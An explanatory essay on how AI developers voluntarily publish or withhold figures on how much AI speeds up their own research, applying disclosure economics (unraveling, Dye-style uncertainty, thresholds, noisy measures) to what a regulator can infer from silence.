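# Voluntary disclosure of AI research speedup and what a developer's silence tells a regulator

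## AI speedup figures and who wants them

Companies that build the most capable AI models use those models to help build the next ones, and some publish figures on how much this speeds up the work. For the most part no law requires them to, so they choose which figures to publish and when. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing inside such a company has to interpret both the figures it receives and the absence of figures the company could have provided. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied the general version of this problem, which is what an audience should conclude when someone who could prove a fact stays silent about it.

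AI research consists largely of experiments. Someone has an idea for changing how a model learns, writes the code to try it, runs that code on a large bank of chips, watches for crashes, reads the results and decides what to try next. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously* (2026) that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. They can now hand over more of the work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. AI already helped most with engineering, especially coding, and one researcher there said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.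 Fourteen months after the workshop, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, although people still choose what to work on.

Toner and colleagues give two reasons why a safety regulator, meaning a public body that can impose duties on developers, should care how fast AI research goes. People read and understand less of the research as AI does more of it, and faster research leaves less time to notice a dangerous capability and prepare for it. Suppose a government needs twelve months to put defences in place after spotting a new kind of AI-assisted cyberattack. At twice the old pace, models advance in those twelve months as much as they used to in twenty-four. That would matter less if work on defences sped up equally, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*,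 suspect that safety research may be harder to speed up, because it is harder to tell whether safety has improved.

Waiting until AI does all of the research would be a mistake, because research could speed up substantially well before then. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the argument in a risk report by the developer Anthropic overlooked this possibility. Toner and colleagues add that a very large acceleration could happen in secret, with few outward signs until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company.

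Some people at the CSET workshop expected the gains to compound, while others expected an early plateau, and each camp could explain evidence that seemed to favour the other. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, acknowledged in August 2026 that even full automation might only maintain the present rate of progress. This uncertainty is a reason for a regulator to want better evidence about pace.

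### What the figures measure

*Speedup* is the pace of a developer's AI progress divided by a stated reference pace, so 2x means twice as fast as the reference. A developer can get very different figures depending on whether it compares its pace with last year's or with that of a hypothetical version of itself that has no AI tools.

Part of any speedup may come from more computing power, more staff or better data. The part that comes from using AI in research is the *AI-attributable speedup*. If a developer moves at 2x but would have moved at 1.25x with the same chips, staff and data and no AI in its research, AI accounts for a factor of 1.6 (2 divided by 1.25). However, nobody observes the 1.25. OpenAI had this problem with its own data. Experiments per researcher rose through 2026 along with the use of its coding tool, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly. The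 AI-attributable part is of particular interest to a regulator because it can compound, as a better model speeds up work on the next one.

Developers rarely publish a speedup in this strict sense. They publish *speedup figures*, numbers they offer as evidence of speedup, and these measure different things.

The simplest figure is the share of code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues cite half of new code at Google, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts that company's share above 80%. A share has no fixed relation to the pace of research, or even of coding. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines a day by hand, and AI now writes 80% of its code. If its members still write 100 lines a day, the total has risen fivefold to 500. If they now write 20, the total is still 100 and the team is producing code no faster than before.

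Developers can also count how long their agents run. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, total agent time was lower than total human time. This measure counts effort rather than results, so an agent that spends eight hours on an approach that fails still adds a full workday to the total.

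Task success rates are a closer measure of output, since they record how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. But they depend heavily on how success is defined. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, yet people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Anthropic counts a session as a success only if the agent needed no corrections, so many of OpenAI's successes would not qualify. At both companies, an AI model judges success.

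Staff surveys ask researchers how much faster or more productive they are with AI. They are cheap to run and cover work that no test covers, but METR (2026) calls them "flawed but useful" because respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Chan and colleagues expect errors in both directions. People may overrate a tool because it is new, while those who are used to it may stop noticing how much it helps, or stop thinking of an automated task as part of their job. METR's own survey asks about speed and value separately. That seems right to me, because someone who can do a chore ten times faster will do more chores, and the extra ones are mostly those that were not worth doing before, so value rises less than speed.

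A controlled trial comes closest to showing cause and effect. Researchers compare how people with AI tools, people without them, and sometimes AI working alone perform on comparable tasks. Toner and colleagues mention one notable trial in which AI tools slowed developers down. Those tools dated from early 2025, so we can infer little from the result about the agents of late 2026. Trials usually have this problem. Skilled participants are expensive, the result depends on which tasks the organisers pick, and a later trial with different people is hard to compare with an earlier one.

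A capability index combines a model's scores on many tests into a single number. The speedup is the number of points that successive models gain per year after a chosen date, divided by the number gained per year before it. Of these figures, this one is closest to the definition because it tracks progress itself, but it doesn't show how much of the change AI caused, and it depends heavily on the date chosen. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) notes that Anthropic's index gives 1.86x if the break is placed at one model and 4.28x if it is placed at the next. The result also depends on the index. IFP found a faster recent trend in Anthropic's index but not in the independent one from Epoch AI, a research group.

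### Why the figures diverge

A hypothetical research project takes 100 days, with 50 spent on coding and 50 on choosing experiments, waiting for chips and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and doesn't change the rest, coding takes 5 days and the project takes 55. The speedup for the whole project is 100 divided by 55, or about 1.8x.

If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the overall speedup is 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

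| Pace of the AI-assisted work | Speedup if it was half of all work | Speedup if it was nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.3x | 1.8x |
| 10 times as fast | 1.8x | 5.3x |
| 20 times as fast | 1.9x | 6.9x |
| no time at all | 2x | 10x |

Most speedup figures concern *s*, the gain on the work that AI does well. An outsider who learns that coding has become ten times faster cannot tell whether the whole project has sped up 1.8x or 5.3x without knowing *f*, and developers seldom publish a breakdown of their work that would supply it. The published figure can also grow much faster than the project's overall speedup. In the left-hand column, when coding goes from ten times to twenty times as fast, the project as a whole gains less than 5%.

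The calculation is crude because it assumes a fixed list of jobs, and people rearrange their work when one part of it becomes faster. A team might run twenty rough experiments instead of carefully planning one, and so save time on the thinking as well. The calculation could also overstate the speedup, since new jobs may turn up that AI cannot do, and chips may run short. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck, and OpenAI expects its overall pace of progress to lag behind the specific metrics it publishes.

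METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a real example of two speedup figures that differ. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR put growth on Anthropic's index at 1.9x its earlier rate, while staff with the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Both figures could be accurate. The first compares the company's progress with a period when it already used AI, while the second compares a person's output with what they would produce without AI. A bottleneck of the kind described above could account for much of the remaining gap.

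### Developers and their audiences

A developer that publishes a speedup figure cannot choose who reads it. Investors and customers will tend to like a high figure because it suggests that better products will come sooner. OpenAI repeated its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in *The work now within reach*, an essay about what businesses can gain from more capable models. Rivals are interested because a detailed account of what has sped up research at one company may help them speed up their own. Anthropic gave that reason for its redactions to METR's assessment.

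A high speedup is bad news for a developer that wants light regulation. IFP proposes that the government set thresholds for risky kinds of automated research, with incentives for developers that cross one to move chips and researchers to other work. Chan and colleagues mention minimum levels of human involvement as another rule that policymakers might consider. Under either policy, a developer that proves its research has become much faster gives the regulator a reason to restrict it.

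OpenAI does not fit that description neatly. It says that it and other companies should have a duty to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself, though a company can favour a duty to report without welcoming restrictions. Investors also give developers the opposite incentive. Chan and colleagues expect companies to advertise strong results on research benchmarks and leave out weak ones, so a missing figure could be an embarrassingly low one.

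Regulators have few ways to make developers disclose speedup figures. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues found that evidence on the automation of AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". IFP reported in August that most of the relevant information was not covered by any disclosure requirement, and that state laws in California and New York required nothing specific to automated research.

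Toner and colleagues also explain why the releases are patchy. Companies often have little incentive to spend resources on collecting the data, and the data they do collect may be commercially sensitive. They may also share selectively, to support a story that attracts investment. When a developer publishes nothing, it is hard for a regulator to tell why, because a developer that never measured its speedup looks the same from outside as one that is withholding the result to protect a trade secret or because it fears the regulator's response.

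## Why silence should reveal bad news: the unraveling argument

Economists first studied this problem in markets for ordinary goods, where a seller usually knows more about a product than a buyer does. If buyers cannot tell good products from bad, all products sell at the same price, so the seller of a bad one has reason to keep quiet about its quality. Grossman (1981) concluded in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that keeping quiet no longer works if sellers can prove their products' quality and buyers consider why a seller might be silent.

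Grossman's sellers cannot lie. A diamond merchant who states a weight also promises to take the stone back if it is lighter, so a false claim gains him nothing. But he can still be vague, so if the diamond weighs one ounce, he may say that it weighs at least half an ounce, or say nothing.

Suppose a seller offers a box of apples. Buyers can see from its size that it can hold up to 100, and they know the seller has counted the apples inside. If he says there are at least six, a buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer should expect an empty box, since a seller with even one apple could have mentioned it.

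The general proof works the same way. Suppose one diamond is worth $100 and another $60, and both owners say only that they have a diamond to sell. Buyers who think the two equally likely offer $80. But the owner of the better stone can get $100 by proving what it is, so he does. Buyers then know that anyone who stays vague has the $60 stone. Two sellers whose goods differ in quality therefore cannot make the same statement in equilibrium, where nobody would do better by acting differently.

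Grossman chose conditions that favour a secretive seller. There is only one seller, so no competitor can embarrass him by being more open, and buyers deal with him only once. They reason entirely from his motives, so they don't need to know how well his past statements matched his products. This makes the argument attractive for AI, where few companies build the most capable models and a regulator has only a short history of speedup figures.

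The idea had precursors before 1981. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, also credit Viscusi (1978) and Grossman and Hart (1980), and Grossman presented his result as a generalisation of one from his article with Hart on takeover bids. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion at about the same time as Grossman. His main example was a salesman facing a buyer, but he noted that the model could equally describe a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator.

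### The argument applied to developers

A seller wants buyers to think highly of the product, so buyers should assume that an unlabelled box is empty. A developer that wants light regulation would like the regulator to think its speedup is low, so the regulator should assume that a silent developer's speedup is high.

Suppose a developer's speedup is equally likely to be anywhere from 1x to 3x. Each developer knows its own speedup and has a *verifiable figure* for it, meaning one it can withhold but cannot falsify without detection. The higher the regulator's estimate of a developer's speedup, the stricter the rules it imposes. When a developer is silent, the regulator estimates its speedup as the average for all the developers the regulator expects to be silent.

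If nobody publishes anything, that estimate is 2x. A developer at 2.8x is happy with this, but a developer at 1.3x faces rules meant for a much faster company. It can escape them by publishing its figure, as can every other developer below 2x. Once they have all published, the regulator knows that anyone still silent is between 2x and 3x, and it raises its estimate to 2.5x. A developer at 2.2x, which had no reason to publish when the estimate was 2x, now has one.

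| Round | Speedup of silent developers | Share of developers still silent | Regulator's estimate for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1x to 3x | 100% | 2x |
| 2 | 2x to 3x | 50% | 2.5x |
| 3 | 2.5x to 3x | 25% | 2.75x |
| 4 | 2.75x to 3x | 12.5% | 2.875x |
| 10 | 2.996x to 3x | 0.2% | 2.998x |

The gap between the estimate and 3x halves in every round. Only a developer at exactly 3x has nothing to gain by publishing, because the regulator will end up with the same estimate either way. Economists call this process *unraveling*. Everyone except the worst-placed party discloses, so observers can infer the worst from silence. In the lecture slides *Communication games between managers and market*, Jiang of Duke University gives a reversed version of the example. A firm's value is between 0 and 1, its manager wants a high price, and the price investors would pay if the manager stayed silent falls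 from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on towards zero.

The rounds are steps of reasoning and need not take any time. A developer at 2.9x that can follow the argument to its end will publish immediately, without waiting for slower developers to go first. We can also find the end point directly. Call *c* the *cutoff*, the speedup above which a developer withholds its figure. Silent developers then lie between *c* and 3x, and their average is (*c* + 3)/2. A developer exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between publishing, which gives it an estimate of *c*, and silence, which gives it the average. So

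*c* = (*c* + 3)/2,

and the only solution is *c* = 3. Any lower cutoff would fail. If it were 2.4x, for instance, silent developers would average 2.7x, and one at 2.5x would rather prove its 2.5x than pass for a 2.7x developer.

The argument doesn't require speedups to be spread evenly. The cutoff must always equal the average of all the speedups above it, which can happen only at the top of the range. Suppose nine developers in ten lie between 1x and 2x and the tenth lies between 2x and 3x, with an even spread inside each group. The regulator's first estimate is only 1.6x, which may make silence look attractive to developers with higher speedups. But the next estimates are about 1.95x, 2.34x and 2.67x, and they also keep rising towards 3x.

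### Why vague statements do not help

So far, each developer could either publish its exact speedup or say nothing. It might hope to do better with a true but imprecise statement, such as "our speedup is between 1.5x and 2.5x". Milgrom's proof covers all such statements and relies on a simple fact about averages.

A developer can always prove its exact speedup, so it will never choose a statement that leaves the regulator with an estimate above the truth. Therefore none of the regulator's estimates is too high. A regulator that understands how developers behave will also be right on average. In the example, true speedups average 2x, so its estimates must average 2x as well. If some estimates were too low, others would have to be too high to keep the average at 2x. Since none are too high, every estimate is exactly right.

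The argument has to exclude the case where a regulator has resolved to ignore whatever developers publish. Developers then lose nothing by keeping quiet, and since they publish nothing of interest, the regulator loses nothing by ignoring them. Neither would gain by changing its behaviour alone, so this is an equilibrium by the usual definition. Milgrom considered it unreasonable for a buyer to disregard even very precise information, and he adopted a stricter definition that requires the buyer to act in his own interest on any report he receives. The case seems more plausible for a government agency than for a shopper. An agency with no staff to analyse speedup figures, or no legal power to respond to them, could easily end up ignoring them.

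### The sceptical reader

Milgrom describes his buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism". The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman holds back is as unfavourable as the salesman's statement allows. A regulator with the same attitude would assume each developer has the highest speedup consistent with what it has proved. It would put a developer that proves only "at most 2.5x" at 2.5x, and a silent one at 3x.

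This rule also applies to figures that measure speedup indirectly. Suppose a developer proves that AI has made its coding ten times faster and publishes nothing else. If coding used to be between half and nine-tenths of the work, then by Amdahl's law the overall speedup is between about 1.8x and 5.3x. A sceptical regulator would assume 5.3x, so a developer at 1.8x would have a strong reason to publish the breakdown of its work.

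Within the model, such a regulator makes no mistakes, because the only developer that stays silent really is at 3x. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, separate the argument into two parts. Scepticism makes concealment unprofitable, which is enough to show that full disclosure is a possible outcome. Showing that it is the only possible outcome also requires that, in any group of senders giving the same message, at least one would strictly prefer to leave it. Among developers that want light regulation, that sender is always the one with the lowest speedup.

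Scepticism can also replace competition between informants. Courts often hear both sides on the theory that rivals will bring out what each would like to hide. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that such competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and what the interested parties want. For a decision-maker without those advantages, competition is generally not enough, although it helps more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Developers that all want light regulation share an interest on that question, so a regulator would be unwise to rely on their rivalry in place of its own scepticism.

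Grossman concluded that if sellers can disclose at no cost, they will do so anyway, and a law requiring it achieves nothing. He thought a broad duty might even do harm, because sellers afraid of lawsuits would publish so much irrelevant material that buyers could no longer pick out what mattered. By this reasoning, a government would not need to require AI developers to publish speedup figures. It would only need to punish false figures and assume the worst about any developer that published none. Grossman urged "extreme caution" about his conclusion, since he had not shown how far it extends to cases where disclosure is costly. It also depends on several other assumptions, all of which are open to question for AI developers.

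### What the argument assumes

The figure has to be verifiable. If developers could safely invent figures, they would all claim 1x, and a regulator that knew this would ignore the claims and return to its original estimate of 2x for everyone. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anybody can count, with a doctor's statement that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's remark that AI has transformed its research is closer to the doctor's statement. When quality is too hard to verify, Grossman suggests that a seller can instead offer a warranty against a later event that everyone can observe, such as a car breaking down. Speedup has no obvious equivalent, since no single public event shows that a company's research was faster than it had claimed.

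The unraveling argument holds only if disclosure has no downside for the developer apart from the regulator's reaction to the figure. A developer at 2.9x gains very little by distinguishing itself from one at 3x, so even a small downside, such as giving useful information to a rival, would keep it silent. Grossman says that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly.

The regulator also has to know whether the developer would prefer to show a high figure or a low one. Buyers can assume that a seller wants a higher price, but a developer courting investors could be silent to hide a low figure. Firms can also be unsure what their audience wants to hear, a situation that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses.

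Even when the direction is clear, unraveling requires that the developer gain something from a lower estimate. Ali and colleagues give the example of a buyer who could prove to a monopolist how much he values a good. He has no reason to, because the monopolist would charge him that amount. A regulator could create a similar problem by using a single threshold. Suppose it restricts every developer whose estimated speedup is 2.5x or more and leaves the others alone. If all developers are silent, the estimate is 2x and nobody faces restrictions. A developer at 1.2x gains nothing by proving that its speedup is low, so everyone can stay silent, including the quarter of developers above the threshold. The unraveling never starts unless the regulator assumes the worst of silence from the outset. It does start in the basic example, because the rules tighten with every increase in the estimate, so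 a developer benefits from even a small reduction.

The regulator also has to draw the inference. If it stops at the first round and always treats silence as 2x, every developer above 2x can safely withhold its figure. The silent developers then average 2.5x, and the regulator permanently underestimates them. Participants in the laboratory experiment by Jin and colleagues tended to make this kind of mistake.

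To infer bad news from silence, a regulator needs some knowledge as well as the right attitude. Grossman's buyers can see how big the box is, so they know the worst and best cases. A regulator that believes speedup cannot exceed 3x will assume that a silent developer is at 3x, even if it is really at 5x. The regulator also has to know which figures to ask about. Grossman points out that a house can have so many possible defects that a buyer may have no idea what to ask, and he accepts that a general duty to disclose appears to have benefits in such cases. Speedup could pose a similar problem, because a regulator that has never heard of an internal measurement cannot notice that a developer has left it out.

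Finally, the regulator has to know that the developer has a figure. The buyers in the apple example know that the seller has counted. If they thought he might not have, an unlabelled box could be full, and the seller of an empty one could pass for a seller who had never counted. Milgrom acknowledged that his model is extreme here, since it in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

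A developer without a speedup figure might be able to produce one. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied sellers who can choose whether to test their products, and found that they will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller tested the product and disliked the result, so the seller may as well test and publish. When the law requires sellers to publish any result they have, buyers can believe that a silent seller did not test, so a seller may prefer not to test. However, the result for voluntary disclosure depends on buyers being confident that the seller could easily have tested. A regulator may not have that confidence about speedup, which is expensive to measure well and which developers struggle to define.

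Milgrom suggested modeling concealment by making the number of facts the salesman holds random and impossible to verify. He did not pursue the idea, but others soon did. Farrell's *Voluntary disclosure* (1985) examined how robust the unraveling result is, and later economists cite Farrell alongside Ronald Dye for work on senders who may have nothing to disclose.

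## When the regulator cannot tell whether a developer has a figure

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without changing what it later earns, such as a forecast of annual earnings. Publishing it costs the company nothing, so by the unraveling argument they should publish all of it. One of Dye's two explanations was that investors may not know whether a manager has the information. A manager who has none cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, found that this doubt leads managers to publish good news and withhold bad news.

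The same doubt can protect an AI developer. The *knowledge probability*, *p*, is the chance, in the regulator's view, that a developer holds a verifiable speedup figure. The unraveling argument is the special case in which *p* is 1. A developer without a figure would struggle to prove that it has none, because it would have to show that nobody in the company had ever measured the speedup. Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, slides for a Stanford course, that the model also covers managers who know something but cannot convey it credibly. A developer whose research director has only a confident hunch about speedup therefore counts as having no figure.

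### Where the unraveling stops

Suppose there are 200 developers, with speedups spread evenly between 1x and 3x. Of these, 150 have a figure and 50 do not, so *p* is 0.75. Having a figure is unrelated to speedup, and every developer still wants a low estimate. These numbers, and those derived from them below, are illustrative and not based on data about any real company.

In the first round, as before, the developers with a figure below 2x publish. There are 75 of them, which leaves 125 silent. Of those, the 75 with a figure average 2.5x, but the 50 without one still average 2x, because the slower ones among them had nothing to publish and so stayed silent too. The regulator's estimate for a silent developer rises to 2.3x, rather than the 2.5x it would reach if every developer had a figure.

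Developers with figures between 2x and 2.3x now publish too, and the regulator's estimate for silent developers gradually rises to 2.33x, where it stops. By then 100 developers have published, 50 are withholding a figure and 50 have none. The withholders average 2.67x and those without a figure average 2x, so silent developers average 2.33x. A developer with a figure of 2.5x has no reason to publish it, because the regulator will assume a lower figure if it stays silent. The developers without a figure keep the average down, and they cannot leave the silent group however harshly the regulator judges it.

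### Deriving the cutoff

The algebra is easier on a scale from 0 to 1, so let *u* = (cutoff − 1)/2. A 2x cutoff then gives *u* = 0.5, and a 3x cutoff gives *u* = 1.

The silent group has two parts. A share 1 − *p* of all developers have no figure, and they average 1/2 on this scale. A further share *p*(1 − *u*) have a figure above the cutoff, and they average (1 + *u*)/2. The regulator's estimate for a silent developer is the average over both parts, weighted by their size:

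estimate = (1 − *p*·*u*²) / (2(1 − *p*·*u*)).

As before, a developer exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between publishing and silence, so this estimate must equal *u*. Multiplying out gives

*p*·*u*² − 2*u* + 1 = 0,

and the only solution between 0 and 1 is

*u* = (1 − √(1 − *p*)) / *p*.

By this formula, the share of all developers that publish, *p*·*u*, is 1 − √(1 − *p*), so a share √(1 − *p*) are silent. Developers without a figure are 1 − *p* of the total. Dividing that by the silent share gives their share of silent developers, which is also √(1 − *p*). The remaining 1 − √(1 − *p*) of silent developers have a figure and are withholding it.

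| Knowledge probability *p* (illustrative) | Cutoff, and estimate for silence | Share of developers silent | Share of the silent that are hiding a figure | Share of all developers hiding a figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.17x | 71% | 29% | 21% |
| 0.75 | 2.33x | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 2.82x | 10% | 90% | 9% |

Because of the square root, some developers can still conceal their figures even when the regulator has very little doubt that they have one. To halve the number of silent developers, the regulator has to cut the proportion of developers without a figure by three quarters. Even when only one developer in a hundred lacks a figure, those with figures above 2.82x can hide among the developers without one, whom they outnumber nine to one.

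The number of developers concealing a figure rises until *p* reaches 0.75, then falls. It is higher at 0.75 than at 0.5 because more developers have a figure to hide. So if developers begin to measure their speedup more often, a regulator could at first face more deliberate silence, though it would also have more reason to suspect each silent developer.

The regulator's estimates are right only on average here, whereas in the unraveling argument each one was exactly right. At *p* = 0.75, the regulator estimates 2.33x for every silent developer, but those hiding a figure average 2.67x and those without one average 2x. The errors cancel out across the group, but companies without a figure face stricter rules than they should, and fast companies hiding a figure face rules that are too light.

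The realistic value of *p* depends on what the outsiders want to know. Smith finds the model plausible for drug trials, whose results arrive at times that investors cannot observe, but is less sure about earnings forecasts, because a firm almost certainly has some worthwhile information about its own earnings. When managers clearly have the information, Smith thinks the cost of disclosing it is a more likely reason for silence. An AI developer surely has some impression of how fast its research is going, but that impression is not yet a figure it could prove.

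### Why the cutoff equals the estimate for silence

The table has a single column for the cutoff and the regulator's estimate for a silent developer because the two are always equal. A developer publishes its figure only if it is lower than that estimate. The regulator has to base the estimate on the developers that stay silent, and solving the quadratic gives the one value that meets both conditions.

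Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2010), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, modeled managers who want a high valuation. They showed that, at this point, investors give a silent firm the lowest valuation that any pattern of disclosure could justify. For developers that want a low estimate, the result is reversed, so the estimate for a silent developer is the highest that any pattern of publishing and withholding could justify.

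In the example with 200 developers, the regulator treats silence as a speedup of 2.33x, which is the average for the silent group, and every withholder is above that. The average would fall if a withholder at 2.8x published, because the group would lose an above-average speedup, or if a developer at 1.5x withheld its figure, because the group would gain a below-average one. The regulator is still assuming the worst, as in the unraveling argument, but the worst it can reasonably assume is now 2.33x. It would be wrong to put every silent developer at 3x, because half of them have no figure to publish.

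There is also only one such equilibrium. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) give a short proof in *Random Disclosure Costs*. Suppose the same example had two equilibria, one where the regulator estimates a silent developer's speedup at 2.2x and one where it estimates 2.4x. A developer without a figure always gets the estimate for silence, so its estimate would be higher in the 2.4x case. A developer with a figure gets either its own speedup or the estimate for silence, whichever is lower, and that is at least as high in the 2.4x case. The average of all the estimates would therefore be higher in the 2.4x case. But, as in Milgrom's proof, the estimates have to average 2x in both, so the two cases cannot both be equilibria.

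If a developer at 2.8x tried to improve on silence with a vague but true statement, such as "our speedup is below 2.9x", it would reveal that it had measured its speedup, because a company with no figure could not prove even that. The regulator could then apply the scepticism of the unraveling argument and assume 2.9x. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, allow senders to make such statements and still find that senders either reveal everything or say nothing. They also find that any doubt about whether the sender is informed, however small, rules out full disclosure.

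Bertomeu and colleagues show that, in theory, a developer without a figure could still distinguish itself by making a public sacrifice. Suppose the regulator puts a developer at 2x if it makes the sacrifice and at 3x if it neither publishes nor makes the sacrifice. If the developer loses as much from the sacrifice as it gains by being put at 2x instead of 3x, one with a figure of 2.8x will prefer to publish. Only developers without a figure will make the sacrifice, so those with one can no longer hide among them. However, developers without a figure end up no better off than if the regulator had put them at 3x and they had sacrificed nothing. Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that the parties would settle on such an arrangement.

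### The spread of speedups matters

In the unraveling argument, the regulator inferred a speedup of 3x from silence, however speedups were distributed. Once some developers have no figure, the inference depends heavily on what the regulator believes about the typical developer.

Suppose again that nine developers in ten have speedups between 1x and 2x and the tenth has one between 2x and 3x. The average is 1.6x, so a developer without a figure looks fairly slow. At *p* = 0.75 the cutoff is only 1.84x, and a developer at 3x can pass for one at 1.84x by saying nothing. Even at *p* = 0.99 the cutoff is 2.56x, compared with 2.82x when speedups are evenly spread. Silence hides very fast developers best when they are rare, and a regulator may well believe that they are rare, so this case is more worrying than the even one.

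The calculation also assumes that developers without a figure are as fast as the rest. But companies whose research has sped up a lot may have more reason to measure it, so those without figures may tend to be slower. Acharya and colleagues allow for such a difference in their model. It lowers the regulator's estimate of a silent company's speedup, and with it the cutoff, so fast companies that have figures look even slower when they stay silent.

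### A regulator that acts only above a threshold

The regulator with a single threshold imposes one measure, such as a cap on automated research, only on developers whose speedup it estimates at 2.5x or more. As before, every developer may then stay silent. But suppose, in the regulator's favour, that every developer with a figure below 2.5x publishes it anyway, which makes the regulator's estimate for the silent group as high as possible.

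Take 90 developers, of which 80 have a figure, so that *p* is 8/9. Sixty of the 80 are below 2.5x and publish. The other 20 are above it, average 2.75x and stay silent, as do the ten developers without a figure, which average 2x. The 30 silent developers together average

(20 × 2.75 + 10 × 2) / 30 = 2.5.

This is just enough to justify the measure. At any lower *p*, the silent group has a larger share of developers without a figure, and its average falls below 2.5x. At *p* = 0.75, for example, the average is 2.32x. The regulator then has no grounds to act against a silent developer, so every developer above 2.5x can stay silent without facing the measure.

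The threshold result comes from solving the same quadratic for *p*, which gives *p* = (2*u* − 1)/*u*². A speedup of 2.5x corresponds to *u* = 0.75, so *p* = 8/9. With a threshold of 2.2x, the regulator could act on silence once *p* passed about 0.56, but with a threshold of 2.8x, *p* would have to be nearly 0.99. A regulator that intends to intervene only at extreme speedups therefore has to be almost certain that developers hold figures before it can treat silence as a reason to intervene.

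When *p* is above 8/9, the regulator can justify restricting silent developers, but it will also restrict some that have hidden nothing. Suppose there are 80 developers and *p* is 0.95. Then 57 publish figures below 2.5x, 19 withhold figures above it and four have no figure. The 23 silent developers average 2.62x, so the regulator restricts them all. Of the four without a figure, we should expect three to be below 2.5x. Those three would have avoided the restriction if they could have proved their speedup.

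The value of 8/9 assumes that the regulator goes by the average. A regulator could instead act whenever a silent developer is more likely than not to be above 2.5x, in which case the critical value of *p* is 2/3. At that value, eight out of 12 developers would have a figure. Six of those would publish, and the other two would be hiding figures above 2.5x. We should expect one of the four developers with no figure to be above 2.5x as well, which brings the total to three of the six silent developers. A regulator that cares more about missing a fast developer than about burdening a slow one could reasonably act at an even lower *p*, though it would restrict more companies by mistake.

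### When the figure is noisy

The developers in these examples know their speedup exactly, but real measurements are much less reliable. Suppose a developer's figure is accurate half the time and is otherwise a random number between 1x and 3x, and that neither the developer nor the regulator can tell which. If the figure is 2.8x, the best estimate of the speedup is only 2.4x, halfway between the figure and the overall average of 2x.

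At *p* = 0.75, two-thirds of the developers with a figure still publish it, as they would if it were accurate. The noise pulls every estimate towards 2x, including the estimate for silence, so the developers' choices don't change. But the regulator learns less from silence, which now raises its estimate to 2.17x instead of 2.33x. Smith proves a related result for values that follow a bell curve, where neither the average nor the spread affects the probability of disclosure. A regulator therefore cannot judge how widely speedups vary by counting silent developers.

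Better evidence of research speedup tends to be less available. Controlled trials cost more than staff surveys, so fewer developers will have results from one. Penno (1997), in *Information Quality and Voluntary Disclosure*, studied a broad family of possible relationships between the chance of obtaining information and its quality. In every one, better information went with less frequent disclosure over some range, and in some this held over the whole range.

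In the example, 68% of all developers publish a survey result if 90% have one, but only 29% publish a trial result if 50% have one. The share falls partly because fewer developers have a result to publish, and partly because those with bad results can more easily pass as having none. A regulator that accepts only the most rigorous evidence could therefore receive much less evidence, and would have weaker grounds for suspecting the developers that send none.

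The regulator can also add noise by misreading what a developer publishes. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, find that if doubt about who is informed is the only obstacle to disclosure, this noise increases disclosure. The regulator knows that only developers below the cutoff publish, so when it reads a figure close to the cutoff, it suspects that the actual figure is lower and reduces its estimate. That makes publishing attractive to some developers just above the old cutoff.

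### When the regulator sometimes knows who has a figure

A regulator may occasionally find out that a developer has measured its speedup, perhaps because an employee mentions an internal survey. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (1998) models a market in which each investor has some chance of learning whether the firm has private information. In the model, the firm withholds less as that chance rises.

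Ebert and Schneider (2017), in *Is there more voluntary disclosure if investors are better informed?*, separate two opposing effects. Both appear in the earlier case where *p* is 0.75 if we give the regulator an even chance of discovering that a developer has a figure, but not what the figure is. If it discovers that a silent developer has a figure, it knows the developer is a withholder and raises its estimate from 2.33x to 2.74x, the average for withholders. If it discovers nothing, a silent developer is less likely to be a withholder than before, because the regulator would have caught half of the withholders, and its estimate falls from 2.33x to 2.21x.

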